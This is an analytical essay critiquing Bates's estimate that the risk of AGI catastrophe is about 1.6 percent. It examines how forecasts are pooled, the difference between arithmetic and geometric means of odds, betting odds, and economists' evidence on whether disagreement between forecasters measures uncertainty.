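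Another run used the unadjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, including their doubts about whether anyone would build the systems by 2070. Low-risk worlds were again much more common than high-risk ones. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the flaws in Bates's survey, although the extra premise and the deadline also make low results more likely. Bates found the same pattern with a shorter chain of premises.

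To check his method, Bates made 20 slightly different copies of each of Carlsmith's six original probabilities, all within 1 percent of the original. If mixing the answers lowered the risk by itself, the result should have dropped here too, but it stayed at almost exactly Carlsmith's 5 percent. Bates attributes the small remaining spread on the graph to the way he smoothed the curve. Changes this small can't move the product outside a range of about 4.6 to 5.7 percent. The check is good evidence that he multiplied the probabilities correctly and that the wide range of results comes from the wide range of answers. It doesn't test whether differences between people's answers are a good measure of uncertainty.

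### What Bates claims

Bates's main conclusion is that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is below 3 percent. He adds that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think. He believes people who work on AI risk overestimate it because they expect high and low probabilities to balance out. He calls his conclusion mathematically inevitable if a catastrophe requires a series of weighted coin tosses to all come up heads.

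Elsewhere in the essay he is more cautious. He says that the 1.6 percent is what people interested in AI believe, after accounting for the spread in their answers, and that it will be wrong to the extent that they are wrong. He considers this reliance on a survey the weakest part of his argument. He also doesn't insist on the geometric mean, because he thinks any single average hides how widely the results vary, which he considers their most important feature.

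He calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters." His example is that the first AGI might be a copy of a human brain, which could make it both easier to invent and easier to align. The answers to those two questions should then be correlated, but his simulation draws them independently. Early experiments led him to think a better statistician could fix this. He also had only one chain of premises to work with, and it assumes there is a single AGI to worry about. If humans have to contain many of them, success with the first doesn't remove the risk from the next.

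Bates doesn't claim that the risk is negligible or that his figure covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe. He compares 1.6 percent to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, and says he would have to think very hard before agreeing to an operation that dangerous. As a health economist, he expects that most efforts to reduce AI risk that were cost-effective before his essay will remain so. The essay won one of two $25,000 third prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

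## What the mathematics says about the fall to 1.6 percent

Bates started from pooled answers that multiply to 18.7 percent and finished at 1.6 percent. He attributes the fall to taking account of uncertainty about the premises, which the first figure leaves out. But replacing each fixed premise with a range of values does not change the arithmetic mean of the risk when the premises vary independently, as they do in his simulation.

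### Why spread leaves the mean unchanged

Call the probabilities drawn for two premises X and Y. Suppose X takes the value xᵢ with probability aᵢ, and Y takes the value yⱼ with probability bⱼ. Because the draws are independent, that pair of values comes up with probability aᵢbⱼ. Writing E for the arithmetic mean, we have

E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

= (Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼ yⱼ) = E[X] × E[Y].

The lower line only regroups the terms of the upper one. If we treat XY as a single quantity and repeat the argument, the result extends to three premises, and so on up to six. The answer depends only on the mean of each premise, not on how widely the values vary around it.

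For example, suppose two premises each have a probability of either 10 or 90 percent, and a separate coin toss decides each one. The four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their mean is 25 percent, the same as for two premises fixed at 50 percent. Yet three of the four products are below 10 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 12.5 percent. The 81 percent outcome contributes more than 20 of the 25 percentage points in the mean.

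Bates is right that a high draw can't make up for a low one within a single run. Across many runs, though, the arithmetic mean depends on differences, not ratios. With one of the two premises fixed at 50 percent, lowering the other from 50 to 10 percent reduces the product from 25 to 5 percent, a fifth of what it was. Raising it from 50 to 90 percent increases the product to 45 percent, which is less than double. Both changes are 20 percentage points, so they cancel in the mean.

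A long chain of premises can give a low probability even when each premise's probability is fixed, and this is easily mistaken for an effect of uncertainty. A commenter on the essay proposed a simulation of six premises, each set at random between 10 and 90 percent, and gave 0.5⁶, or about 1.5 percent, as an example of the result. Bates welcomed it as a good illustration of his mechanism. But six premises fixed at 50 percent have the same product, so the average is low because there are six steps. Varying the probabilities lowers only the median, to below 1 percent. The closeness of 1.5 percent to Bates's 1.6 percent is a coincidence.

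Bates's comparison of an AI catastrophe to a knockout tournament has the same weakness. A team with an 80 percent chance of winning each match has only a 26 percent chance of winning six in a row, but multiplying the six probabilities already accounts for that drop.

Another commenter pointed out that, by the theorem, multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions should give the simulated mean without any simulation. Bates got 9.74 percent this way, while the arithmetic mean of his 5,000 runs was 9.65 percent. He attributed the gap to missing survey answers, but chance is enough to explain it, since a fresh set of 5,000 runs would typically shift the mean by about 0.2 percentage points. Carrying the spread of opinion through the chain did not lower the mean.

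The theorem requires the premises to be independent. Premises that tend to be high or low together raise the mean of the product. If a single coin flip determined both premises in the example, the product would be either 1 or 81 percent, and its mean would be 41 percent.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

The figure fell because Bates took the geometric mean of odds at a different stage in each calculation. He got 18.7 percent by averaging the odds for each question and then multiplying the six pooled answers. He got 1.6 percent by multiplying the six answers of each synthetic forecaster and then averaging the odds of the 5,000 products.

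| Procedure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each synthetic forecaster's answers, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The order changes the result almost twelvefold with the geometric mean of odds, but only by chance variation with the arithmetic mean. The table also shows that 18.7 percent is a poor baseline. It is nearly double the product of the arithmetic means, so the geometric mean of odds raised the starting figure as well as lowering the final one.

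In the two-premise example, the natural logarithms of the odds for 10 and 90 percent are about −2.2 and +2.2. They average to zero, which corresponds to 50 percent, so pooling each premise before multiplying gives 50 percent of 50 percent, or 25 percent. Multiplying first gives products of 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, whose log odds are not symmetric around zero. They are about −4.6, −2.3, −2.3 and +1.5, and their average of −1.94 converts to 12.5 percent.

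A change of one percentage point shifts the logarithm of the odds much more near 0 or 100 percent than near 50 percent, so forecasts close to either end have the most influence on the geometric mean of odds. Converted back to a probability, that mean is at or below the arithmetic mean of the forecasts when they are all below 50 percent, and at or above it when they are all above 50 percent.

Most answers to Bates's six questions are high, and every pooled answer is above 50 percent. Pooling the odds therefore raised the typical pooled answer to about 76 percent, from about 68 percent with the arithmetic mean. Most products of six answers are low, so pooling their odds lowered the result.

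The order of pooling and multiplying matters especially when an answer is close to certainty. Suppose two people answer 50 and 99.9 percent to one question, and the rest of the chain has a fixed probability of 10 percent. Pooling their odds first gives 96.9 percent for the question and 9.7 percent overall. Multiplying first gives overall risks of 5 and 9.99 percent, which pool to 7.1 percent. If the more confident person had answered 99.9999 percent, pooling first would give almost 10 percent, but multiplying first would still give 7.1 percent, because near-certainty about one premise can't raise that person's overall risk above the 10 percent set by the rest of the chain.

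The spread of answers still matters, because all four figures in the table would be the same if everyone had agreed. A longer chain of premises also makes the choice of average more important. The simplest example uses the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which is 30 percent for answers of 10 and 90 percent, while the arithmetic mean is 50 percent. The arithmetic mean is 1.7 times as large as the geometric mean for one such premise, 2.8 times for two and 21 times for six. In Bates's simulation, the arithmetic mean is about six times the geometric mean of odds. A gap of roughly 35 percent per premise would be enough to produce that difference.

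Hardly any of the fall depends on mixing different people's answers. Bates also multiplied each real respondent's own six answers, and the geometric mean of odds of those products was about 2.3 percent. This is close to 1.6 percent because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of that sum doesn't depend on who gave which answer. This reasoning is exact for the geometric mean of probabilities and nearly holds for the geometric mean of odds, since odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

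The 2.3 percent also casts doubt on Bates's view that the survey answers were consistent. He based that view on how close the 18.7 percent was to the 23.2 percent from respondents' direct estimates. A like-for-like comparison multiplies each person's answers before pooling them, which gives 2.3 percent against 23.2 percent. Part of this tenfold gap may arise because few people would directly estimate the overall risk at 0.001 percent, although six answers can easily multiply to that.

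### A count and a single event

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* lists three features that suit the Fermi paradox to this kind of analysis. The estimate comes from multiplying conditional probabilities, the uncertainty about them often spans several orders of magnitude, and one possible outcome differs enormously from all the others. Bates argues that AI risk shares these features. Even if it does, it lacks another feature on which the Fermi result depends.

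Sandberg and colleagues calculated the probability that a count is zero as exp(−N), where N is the expected count, so spreading out the values of N changed the probability even when their average stayed the same.

Bates wants the chance that one event happens. If the premises' probabilities multiply to p, then p is already that chance, and there is no further formula to apply. Suppose we might live in any of several worlds, where world k has probability wₖ and a risk of catastrophe pₖ. The overall probability is

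P(catastrophe) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ,

which is the arithmetic mean of the risk distribution. Spreading the risks out while keeping their mean the same can't change it.

Bates quotes Scott Alexander's coin-flip example, where the average is misleading because the question is whether any aliens exist. If the coin instead decides whether AI is certain to cause a catastrophe or certain not to, the average risk is 50 percent, which is also the right probability for anyone who hasn't seen the result. A commenter made the same point with less extreme numbers. If the coin decides between a risk of 3 percent and one of 33 percent, the overall risk is 18 percent.

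The examples also differ in what we have observed. We can tell from the empty sky how Alexander's coin landed, but nobody has made a comparable observation about AGI, so for now an estimate of the risk has to include both results of the coin toss.

Bates gives the example of a clothing retailer who learns that the average person has 1.97 legs and orders trousers to match. The trousers don't sell because they fit nobody, so the retailer should have looked at the distribution. But if the retailer sold single shoes and wanted to know how many to order for 1,000 customers, the average would give the right answer, 1,970. The probability of a catastrophe is like the shoe order because it depends only on the average.

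The Fermi argument would apply to AI if the question involved a count. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a separate 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. Suppose instead that either all the systems are harmless or each has a separate 2 percent chance, with both cases equally likely. The expected number of catastrophes is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to about 43 percent, so uncertainty lowers the risk. It has no such effect in Bates's chain, which deals with a single AGI and a single catastrophe.

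### What odds to bet at

The Future Fund defined its probabilities as betting odds, the odds at which it would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against a claim. This definition gives a practical way to choose between the averages.

In the discussion under the essay, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation that ran the fund but had no part in judging the contest, proposed a game with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and the player doesn't know which. The player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. Pressing a button starts the game, which pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss.

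Rheingans-Yoo argues that the player should press the button and treat the chance of winning as 25 percent. If 1,000 players press it, half with each version of coin B, about 5 of the 500 with the 2 percent coin win, and about 245 of the 500 with the 98 percent coin win. The 250 wins bring in $20,000 and the 750 losses cost $15,000, which leaves an average profit of $5 per player.

Someone who relied on the geometric mean of odds would refuse to play. Rheingans-Yoo gives that mean as about 9.85 percent, but this is the odds, √(1/99 × 49/51) ≈ 0.0985. The probability is 0.0985/1.0985, or about 9.0 percent. The slip doesn't harm his argument, because both figures are below the 20 percent chance of winning needed to make the game worth playing. At 9.0 percent, a player would expect to lose about $11.

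An earlier example in the discussion used a coin that lands heads either 1 or 99 percent of the time. Those odds are symmetrical, so both averages give 50 percent and the example can't distinguish between them. With 1 and 49 percent, the averages differ, and only the arithmetic mean predicts how often people will win.

Bates at first suggested in a footnote that the geometric mean of odds would be right for a different kind of bet, one with a penalty that grows as a forecast becomes more overconfident or underconfident. The Brier score works this way. It charges the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the coin game, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of

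0.25 × (1 − q)² + 0.75 × q²,

which is lowest when q is 0.25. A forecast of 25 percent has an expected penalty of 0.188, compared with 0.213 for a forecast of 9 percent. Scoring rules based on logarithms also favor 25 percent. After a commenter questioned the footnote, Bates withdrew it.

Rheingans-Yoo would still use the geometric mean to combine experts' estimates of each premise. He would then work with a distribution for every premise, take the arithmetic mean of the resulting risks, and act on that. This separates pooling opinions from turning a distribution of risks into a probability, whereas Bates used the geometric mean for both.

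If we take the simulation at face value, the probability to bet at is therefore 9.65 percent. That is below the fund's 15 percent but above the 7 percent that Bates says is already a major change by the contest's standards.

The runs themselves show that 1.6 percent can't be the overall probability. Commenters read from Bates's chart that 7.6 percent of runs have a risk above 35 percent. Even if every other run had no risk at all, the overall probability would be more than

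0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 0.0266,

or about 2.7 percent. Bates also reports that around 5 percent of runs have a risk of 50 percent or more. Counting those at 50 percent raises the minimum to about 3.4 percent, which is above even his threshold for a low-risk world.

### The same risk with different distributions

In another example, Rheingans-Yoo imagines drawing a ball from a series of urns, with an overall 10 percent chance that the ball is dangerous. The draw can take place in two stages, with the choice of urn determining the risk of the final draw. He gives three ways of dividing up the risk. The averages and the share of low-risk cases in the table follow from his numbers.

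| Possible risks after choosing an urn | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Chance of a risk below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 0.1% with probability 90%, or 99.1% with probability 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 90% |

The chance of drawing a dangerous ball is the same in all three versions. But the geometric mean of odds falls from 10 percent to 0.3 percent, and the share of low-risk cases rises from zero to 90 percent, only because the choice of urn determines more of the outcome. If it determined the outcome completely, nine urns in ten would carry no risk and the tenth would always produce a dangerous ball.

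A statement such as "half of all possible worlds are low-risk" is hard to interpret without knowing what differs between the worlds. One could say that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of heads in every world, or that it is certain to land heads in half of them and tails in the rest. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. Which one is useful depends on what people could find out or change before the coin lands.

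### Bates's replies and the claims that survive

Bates told his critics that both averages are defensible and that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. He conceded that he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to choose it here. He thought the choice depended on whether his simulated results still resemble forecasts, which would favor the geometric mean, or have become more like outcomes, which would favor the arithmetic mean.

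His main conclusion, that we probably live in a low-risk world, depends on treating each run as a possible world and the share of low-risk runs as the probability that we live in one. The overall risk then has to be the arithmetic mean of the risks across runs. If the runs are forecasts instead, there is a case for the geometric mean, but then 51 percent is the share of forecasts that put the risk low, not the probability that we live in a low-risk world.

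Treating the runs as forecasts is also a problem because no one holds a synthetic forecaster's combination of views. The usual argument for the geometric mean applies to people's overall judgments. Bates asked his respondents for those judgments directly, and pooling them with the geometric mean gives 23.2 percent.

His more important reply is that the distribution matters more than any average. In an exchange with another critic, he described two premises, each with a probability of either 3 or 33 percent. The four possible products are 0.09, 0.99, 0.99 and 10.89 percent, so the risk is below 1 percent in three cases out of four. He argues that someone in a low-risk world should prepare differently from someone in a high-risk one. This is reasonable if we can find out which world we live in, but it doesn't support the lower figure as an estimate of the risk. The mean of the four products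 is 3.24 percent, exactly what we get by multiplying the premises' mean probabilities, which are 18 percent each.

These objections do not change the shape of Bates's distribution, because multiplying widely varying probabilities does produce many low results and a few very high ones. If his inputs fairly describe our uncertainty about separate premises, the risk is about as likely to be below 3 percent as above it. Someone can consistently believe this and put the overall risk at nearly 10 percent.

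The mathematics does not support his claims that the best estimate is 1.6 percent and that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think. It also does not support his general explanation that experts overestimate the risk because they neglect uncertainty. Someone who answers 50 percent because they are unsure whether a premise's probability is 10 or 90 percent has already taken that uncertainty into account. If the premises are independent, multiplying such answers gives the right overall probability.

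A narrower version of the explanation could still be true. People may answer with the value they consider most likely instead of the average of the values they consider possible. Suppose that, for each of six premises, someone sees a four in five chance that the probability is 90 percent and a one in five chance that it is 10 percent. The average is 74 percent. Six answers of 90 percent multiply to 53 percent, whereas six of 74 percent multiply to 16 percent, so answering 90 percent would overstate the risk more than threefold. Bates's survey can't show whether respondents did this because it recorded only one number per premise.

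## Whether disagreement between forecasters measures uncertainty

Even the modest conclusion that the risk is about as likely to be below 3 percent as above it assumes that the range of answers to each question fairly measures how uncertain we are about that premise. Bates asked 42 people for one number per question, so he measured how much they disagree. Disagreement is a questionable stand-in for uncertainty because people may disagree much more or much less than they are uncertain. It is also unclear what it would mean to be uncertain about a probability, which already expresses uncertainty.

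### What a chance of a low risk could mean

About 38 percent of Bates's runs fall in his lowest band of risk. He reads this as a 38 percent chance that the risk is very low.

One commenter objected that probabilities of probabilities have no meaning of their own, because they reduce to a single probability. If a coin flip decides whether a risk is 3 percent or 33 percent, the overall risk is 18 percent.

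The levels can remain separate if the inner probabilities are objective chances, which are features of the world that don't depend on what anyone believes. For example, someone might know that a coin either is fair or lands heads 90 percent of the time, without knowing which. Anyone who learned the coin's actual chance of heads should adopt it as their own probability, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle.

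It is hard to say what the objective chance of an AI catastrophe would be. Another commenter pointed out that objective chances usually require a clear random mechanism, and that some people accept them only for quantum events. If the future is already settled, the objective chance of a catastrophe is either 0 or 100 percent. Bates's arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent would then imply about a 90 percent chance that we live in a world with no risk.

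We can more usefully read the inner probability as the estimate we would reach after learning more. The 38 percent is then the chance that some investigation would convince us that the risk is very low. That chance depends on how much we learn. It is zero if we learn nothing, because our estimate stays at 9.65 percent, and about 90 percent if we learn exactly what will happen.

The estimates we might reach after any investigation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the estimate we hold now. If someone puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a test has a four in five chance of lowering that estimate to 2 percent, they must expect it to rise to 42 percent in the remaining case.

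Bates's simulation doesn't specify an investigation that would produce his distribution. We would have to discover, separately for each premise, that one respondent had given exactly the right answer, with every respondent equally likely to be the one. It is hard to imagine research that would show this.

The 38 percent could also be just the share of synthetic forecasters who put the risk very low. Bates comes close to this reading when he describes his headline figure as what people interested in AI believe. That share is meaningful, but it is a probability only if the spread of opinions matches the uncertainty that the evidence leaves.

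### The house with faulty wiring

Bates defended his approach with an example. You buy a house in a neighborhood where some houses have faulty wiring, and the realtor tells you that yours has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that an electrician named Smith did the faulty wiring. A house that Smith wired has a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and any other house has a 1 percent chance.

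Bates argues that your house has a risk of either 1 or 50 percent, not 10, and that each calls for a different response. If the risk is 1 percent, you can save money on insurance, but if it is 50 percent, you should sell the house or replace the wiring. Planning for a 10 percent risk would lead to a compromise that suits neither case.

The numbers are consistent if there is about an 18 percent chance that Smith wired your house. If every house had an independent 10 percent chance of fire each year, the chance of at least one fire in five years would be 41 percent. It is only 22 percent because the fires are concentrated in the houses Smith wired. A fire in the first year would raise the probability that Smith did the wiring from 18 to 92 percent. If you repaired the damage but kept the wiring, the chance of another fire the next year would be 46 percent.

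The commenter who raised the issue of objective chances replied that information about Smith is just more evidence, and that you should combine how good an electrician he was with how likely he is to have worked on your house to get one final probability of fire. This is correct for the coming year, when your probability is 10 percent until you find out more. But the split is still useful, because you can look up who did the wiring and you know how the answer would change your estimate. The split doesn't require objective chances, since "an 18 percent chance of a 50 percent risk" is shorthand for an 18 percent chance that Smith wired the house and a 50 percent chance of fire if he did.

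The example works because the two levels of risk correspond to a fact that someone can name and check. Bates's survey has no equivalent of Smith. A low draw in his simulation reflects only that one respondent gave a low answer.

Another commenter suggested filling the gap by having the outer probabilities describe how difficult the alignment problem is, and the inner ones describe what might happen at each level of difficulty, depending on what people do. That would give Bates's "worlds" a clear meaning, but his questions don't separate difficulty from people's actions. For example, whether AGI goes on to disempower humanity depends on both.

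### Two people who both answer 50 percent

Respondents who give the same answer can have very different views about which world we live in. A commenter imagined one person who is certain that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and that nothing anyone learns before then will help predict the result. Another person thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy (a 99 percent chance of survival) or very hard (a 1 percent chance). Both put the risk at 50 percent. The survey recorded only one number per question, so their answers would be identical.

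Suppose a chain has four independent premises and every forecaster answers 50 percent to each. Every synthetic forecaster then has an overall risk of 6.25 percent, and there are no low-risk worlds. This is accurate if everyone thinks of each premise as a coin toss that nobody can predict.

If everyone instead believes that each premise's probability is either 1 or 99 percent, there are 16 equally likely combinations. In one of them, all four premises are at 99 percent and the overall risk is 96 percent. In the other 15, at least one premise is at 1 percent, so the overall risk is below 1 percent. The share of low-risk worlds should be 94 percent, but the simulation would still put it at zero because everyone gave the same answers.

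Disagreement can also exceed uncertainty. As Kwa's comment showed, some of the spread in answers to the fifth question probably comes from the question's wording rather than from uncertainty about AI.

The commenter who described the two people suspected that most real respondents resemble the one who is unsure how hard alignment is. If so, the simulation leaves out much of the respondents' uncertainty.

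### How disagreement and individual uncertainty add up

Statisticians have an exact formula for combining the two. Suppose n forecasters each give a probability distribution for some quantity X, such as next year's inflation rate. Forecaster i's distribution has a mean of μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ², where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. We combine the distributions by choosing a forecaster at random and drawing a value from that person's distribution. If μ is the average of the forecasters' means, the law of total variance gives

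Var(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the average individual uncertainty and the second is the disagreement. The mean of X² under forecaster i is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging this over all forecasters and subtracting μ² gives the total variance. The second term comes from subtracting μ² from the average of μᵢ².

Suppose one economist expects inflation of 2 percent and another expects 4 percent, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 percentage point. The average individual variance is 1 and the disagreement, measured as the variance of the two forecasts, is also 1, so the total variance is 2 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.4 points. Two economists who both expect 3 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, have about the same total uncertainty but no disagreement.

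Bates's simulation contains only the second term, since a single number has no range around it. If the formula applies, his distribution for each premise is too narrow. Correcting this would help his argument in one respect, because widening the distributions without changing their means would usually lower the geometric mean of odds further, though not the arithmetic mean.

However, adding the two terms mechanically can be a mistake. The formula treats the forecasters as rival hypotheses with equal weight. A forecaster who has read the others' arguments may already have widened their own range in response, and in that case adding the disagreement would count the same uncertainty twice. Differences that come from misreading the question should be left out.

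The formula also has a surprising consequence for a single event that either happens or doesn't. Let X be 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there is not. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of p, the variance of X under that forecast is p(1 − p). The table compares two pairs of forecasters with the same average probability.

| Forecasts | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Total variance |
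|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A group's total uncertainty depends only on the arithmetic mean of its forecasts, so for a given mean, more disagreement goes with less individual uncertainty. A group whose members disagree strongly about whether a catastrophe will happen is no more uncertain as a whole than a group whose members all give the first group's average forecast.

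Bates's premises are also either true or false, so the spread in his answers can add information only if it shows how the probability of each premise depends on facts we don't yet know.

### Evidence from economic forecasters

Economists have often used disagreement between forecasters to measure uncertainty because most surveys collect only point forecasts. A few surveys also ask each participant for a full probability distribution, so researchers can check whether disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty.

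*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1992) uses a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States. Participants forecast growth in gross national product and inflation for a calendar year, and assigned probabilities to intervals one percentage point wide, such as 9.0 to 9.9 percent. The analysis covers forecasts for 1969 to 1981 by 80 people who had each responded at least 12 times, and includes more than 3,300 individual probability distributions.

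The table compares the standard deviation of the point forecasts, which measures disagreement, with the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own distributions, both in percentage points. The correlations show how closely the two moved together from year to year.

| Quarters until the end of the target year | GNP growth: disagreement | GNP growth: individual uncertainty | GNP growth: correlation | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: individual uncertainty | Inflation: correlation |
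|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.28 |
| About 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| About 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| About 4.5 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| All together | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Disagreement was smaller than individual uncertainty in every row except the one for the longest forecasts of GNP growth. Squaring the figures in the last row gives a rough estimate of disagreement's share of the total variance, about 40 percent for GNP growth and about 30 percent for inflation. A simulation built only on the point forecasts would have left out more than half of the variance.

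The correlations are mostly positive but uneven, and Zarnowitz and Lambros warn that their samples are small, with only 10 to 13 years of data for each separate horizon. When they pooled all the horizons, a one percentage point rise in disagreement went with a rise of only about 0.2 points in individual uncertainty. Disagreement also varied much more from year to year than individual uncertainty did. They doubt that real uncertainty about the economy is so erratic, and suggest that forecasters may pay more attention to one another when the outlook is unclear, to avoid standing out with a large error. This would bring their point forecasts closer together when they are least sure of them.

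Relying on disagreement can also hide a real pattern. In the same data, individual forecasters tended to be less certain when the average inflation forecast was higher. The correlation between the average forecast and individual uncertainty was between 0.87 and 0.95 at the three longer horizons, but the correlation between the average forecast and disagreement was never above 0.46. A researcher with only the point forecasts could easily have missed the connection.

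The economists Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy, however, later found little evidence that disagreement is a useful substitute for uncertainty. In *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (2010), they compared point forecasts of US inflation with probability distributions from the same people.

*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) examines individual forecasters in a European Central Bank survey, which has about 50 participants each quarter. It compares the width of each person's probability distribution with the distance between that person's forecast and everyone else's. The two were largely unrelated for inflation, economic growth and unemployment. Some people consistently gave wider distributions than others, while disagreement tended to rise and fall for everyone at once. The width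 of someone's distribution therefore seems to depend largely on that person's habits.

Rich and Tracy report mixed results in their review of other research. Lahiri and Sheng (2010) found that disagreement and uncertainty moved together only in periods of low volatility. Boero and colleagues found little connection in a Bank of England survey in 2008, but a strong one in 2015, after adding data from the financial crisis. The first result suggests that disagreement tracks uncertainty in calm periods, and the second that it does so only when the data include a crisis, so neither gives us a rule we could apply to AI.

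There is some evidence on the other side. *Disagreement versus uncertainty* (2016) tested whether the spread of point forecasts helps to predict the range of possible outcomes for the US economy. A model with one adjustable parameter performed well, although more complicated models risked overfitting. Rich and Tracy also found that people whose forecasts were further from the others' made larger revisions later, whereas people's stated uncertainty was unrelated to the size of their revisions. Disagreement may therefore help to predict how far opinions will move as evidence arrives, which is the most sensible reading of Bates's distribution. But people with unusual forecasts may also revise more because their first answers contained mistakes.

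A positive correlation between disagreement and uncertainty wouldn't be enough to justify Bates's simulation, which uses the size of the disagreement as the size of the uncertainty. Even if the two always rose and fell together, one could be five times as large as the other. The one-parameter model used past economic outcomes, but there are no past AGI catastrophes from which to estimate the right multiple.

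Figures from economic forecasting can't show how much of the total uncertainty about AI risk is disagreement between forecasters. Economic forecasters share most of their data and see the results within a year or so. People who forecast AI catastrophes share much less information and get no such feedback, which could make disagreement a larger part of the total. The rise in disagreement among economic forecasters at longer horizons also suggests this, but extending a pattern from five quarters to several decades is little better than a guess.

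The survey data also count weakly against the narrower version of Bates's explanation for high estimates of AI risk, that people answer with their most likely value instead of their average. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that point forecasts were usually close to the means of the same people's distributions. Only about one regular forecaster in four had a gap of more than a percentage point between the two in at least 20 percent of their forecasts. This evidence is weak because the mean and the most likely value are nearly the same when a distribution is symmetrical, and someone's beliefs about a premise in an AI argument may be very lopsided.

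### Ranges in models of AI risk

Bates argued in the comments that it would be radical to claim we know the AI premises better than doctors know the effect of a cancer drug after a clinical trial. A trial might estimate that a drug works 50 percent better than its rivals without ruling out that it is no better. This is a fair reason to expect wide ranges. But the range around a trial result depends on how much patients' outcomes vary and how many patients took part. The spread of 42 doctors' opinions of the drug could be much wider or narrower than that range.

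Carlsmith's estimates allow a rough comparison between one person's uncertainty and the disagreement in Bates's survey. His low-end and high-end figures for the six premises gave overall risks of about 1 and 40 percent. According to figures that commenters read from Bates's chart, about three-fifths of the synthetic forecasts lie between 1 and 35 percent. One person's uncertainty can therefore cover much of the range produced by disagreement among 42 people. The comparison is loose because Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070, and his extremes assume low figures for all six premises or high figures for all six.

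If each expert supplied a distribution, a model could use both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, but the result would depend on how the model combined the distributions. Suppose one expert thinks further research would put the probability of a premise at either 10 or 30 percent, and another thinks it would be either 60 or 80 percent. Each considers their two values equally likely.

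| Method | Possible values of the premise | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only each expert's average, as in Bates's simulation | 20% or 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Average the two low values and the two high values | 35% or 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Choose an expert at random, then one of that expert's values | 10%, 30%, 60% or 80% | 45% | 27 points |

Averaging the experts' ranges removes their disagreement, and the resulting distribution doesn't include any value that either expert considered possible. Choosing an expert at random keeps both the disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty, in line with the law of total variance. In this example, Bates's method captures nearly the full spread because the disagreement is much larger than either expert's own uncertainty. For the two people who both answered 50 percent, it would capture none of the spread.

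Bates tried fitting smooth curves to the survey answers and considered drawing from distributions instead of individual answers. That might help with other problems, but a curve fitted to 42 point estimates still describes only how much the respondents disagree. To learn how uncertain each respondent was, he would have had to ask them.

Even good data on individual ranges would not explain why people disagree. In its Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that much of the disagreement stemmed from fundamental differences in worldview. If that is also true of Bates's respondents, new evidence about a single premise might barely reduce their disagreement. The spread in their answers would then be a poor guide to how much an investigation could change our estimate.

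### When it pays to find out which world we are in

Bates advises spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and preparing a strategy for each. In a high-risk world, we might give up many of the economic benefits of AGI for safety. In a low-risk world, we might treat AGI as we treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on voluntary precautions and responding on a large scale if something goes wrong. He thinks the information could be worth trillions of dollars, because in a low-risk world we wouldn't need to build expensive protections. His preferred research question is whether humans could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

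The value of information is economists' term for the benefit of finding something out before acting. To calculate it for the house, suppose that a fire would cost $100,000, that rewiring costs $15,000 and reduces the risk to 1 percent, and that the owner only cares about the coming year.

Without knowing who did the wiring, the owner faces an expected loss of $10,000 by doing nothing and $16,000 by rewiring, so doing nothing is better. An owner who can find out first will rewire only if Smith did the work. The expected loss is then $16,000 in 18 percent of cases and $1,000 in the rest, or about $3,800 overall. Finding out is therefore worth up to about $6,200.

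A difference between estimates matters to a decision only when it could change what someone does. If the builder had said instead that the risk was either 9 or 11 percent, the information would have no value to the owner, who would leave the wiring alone in both cases.

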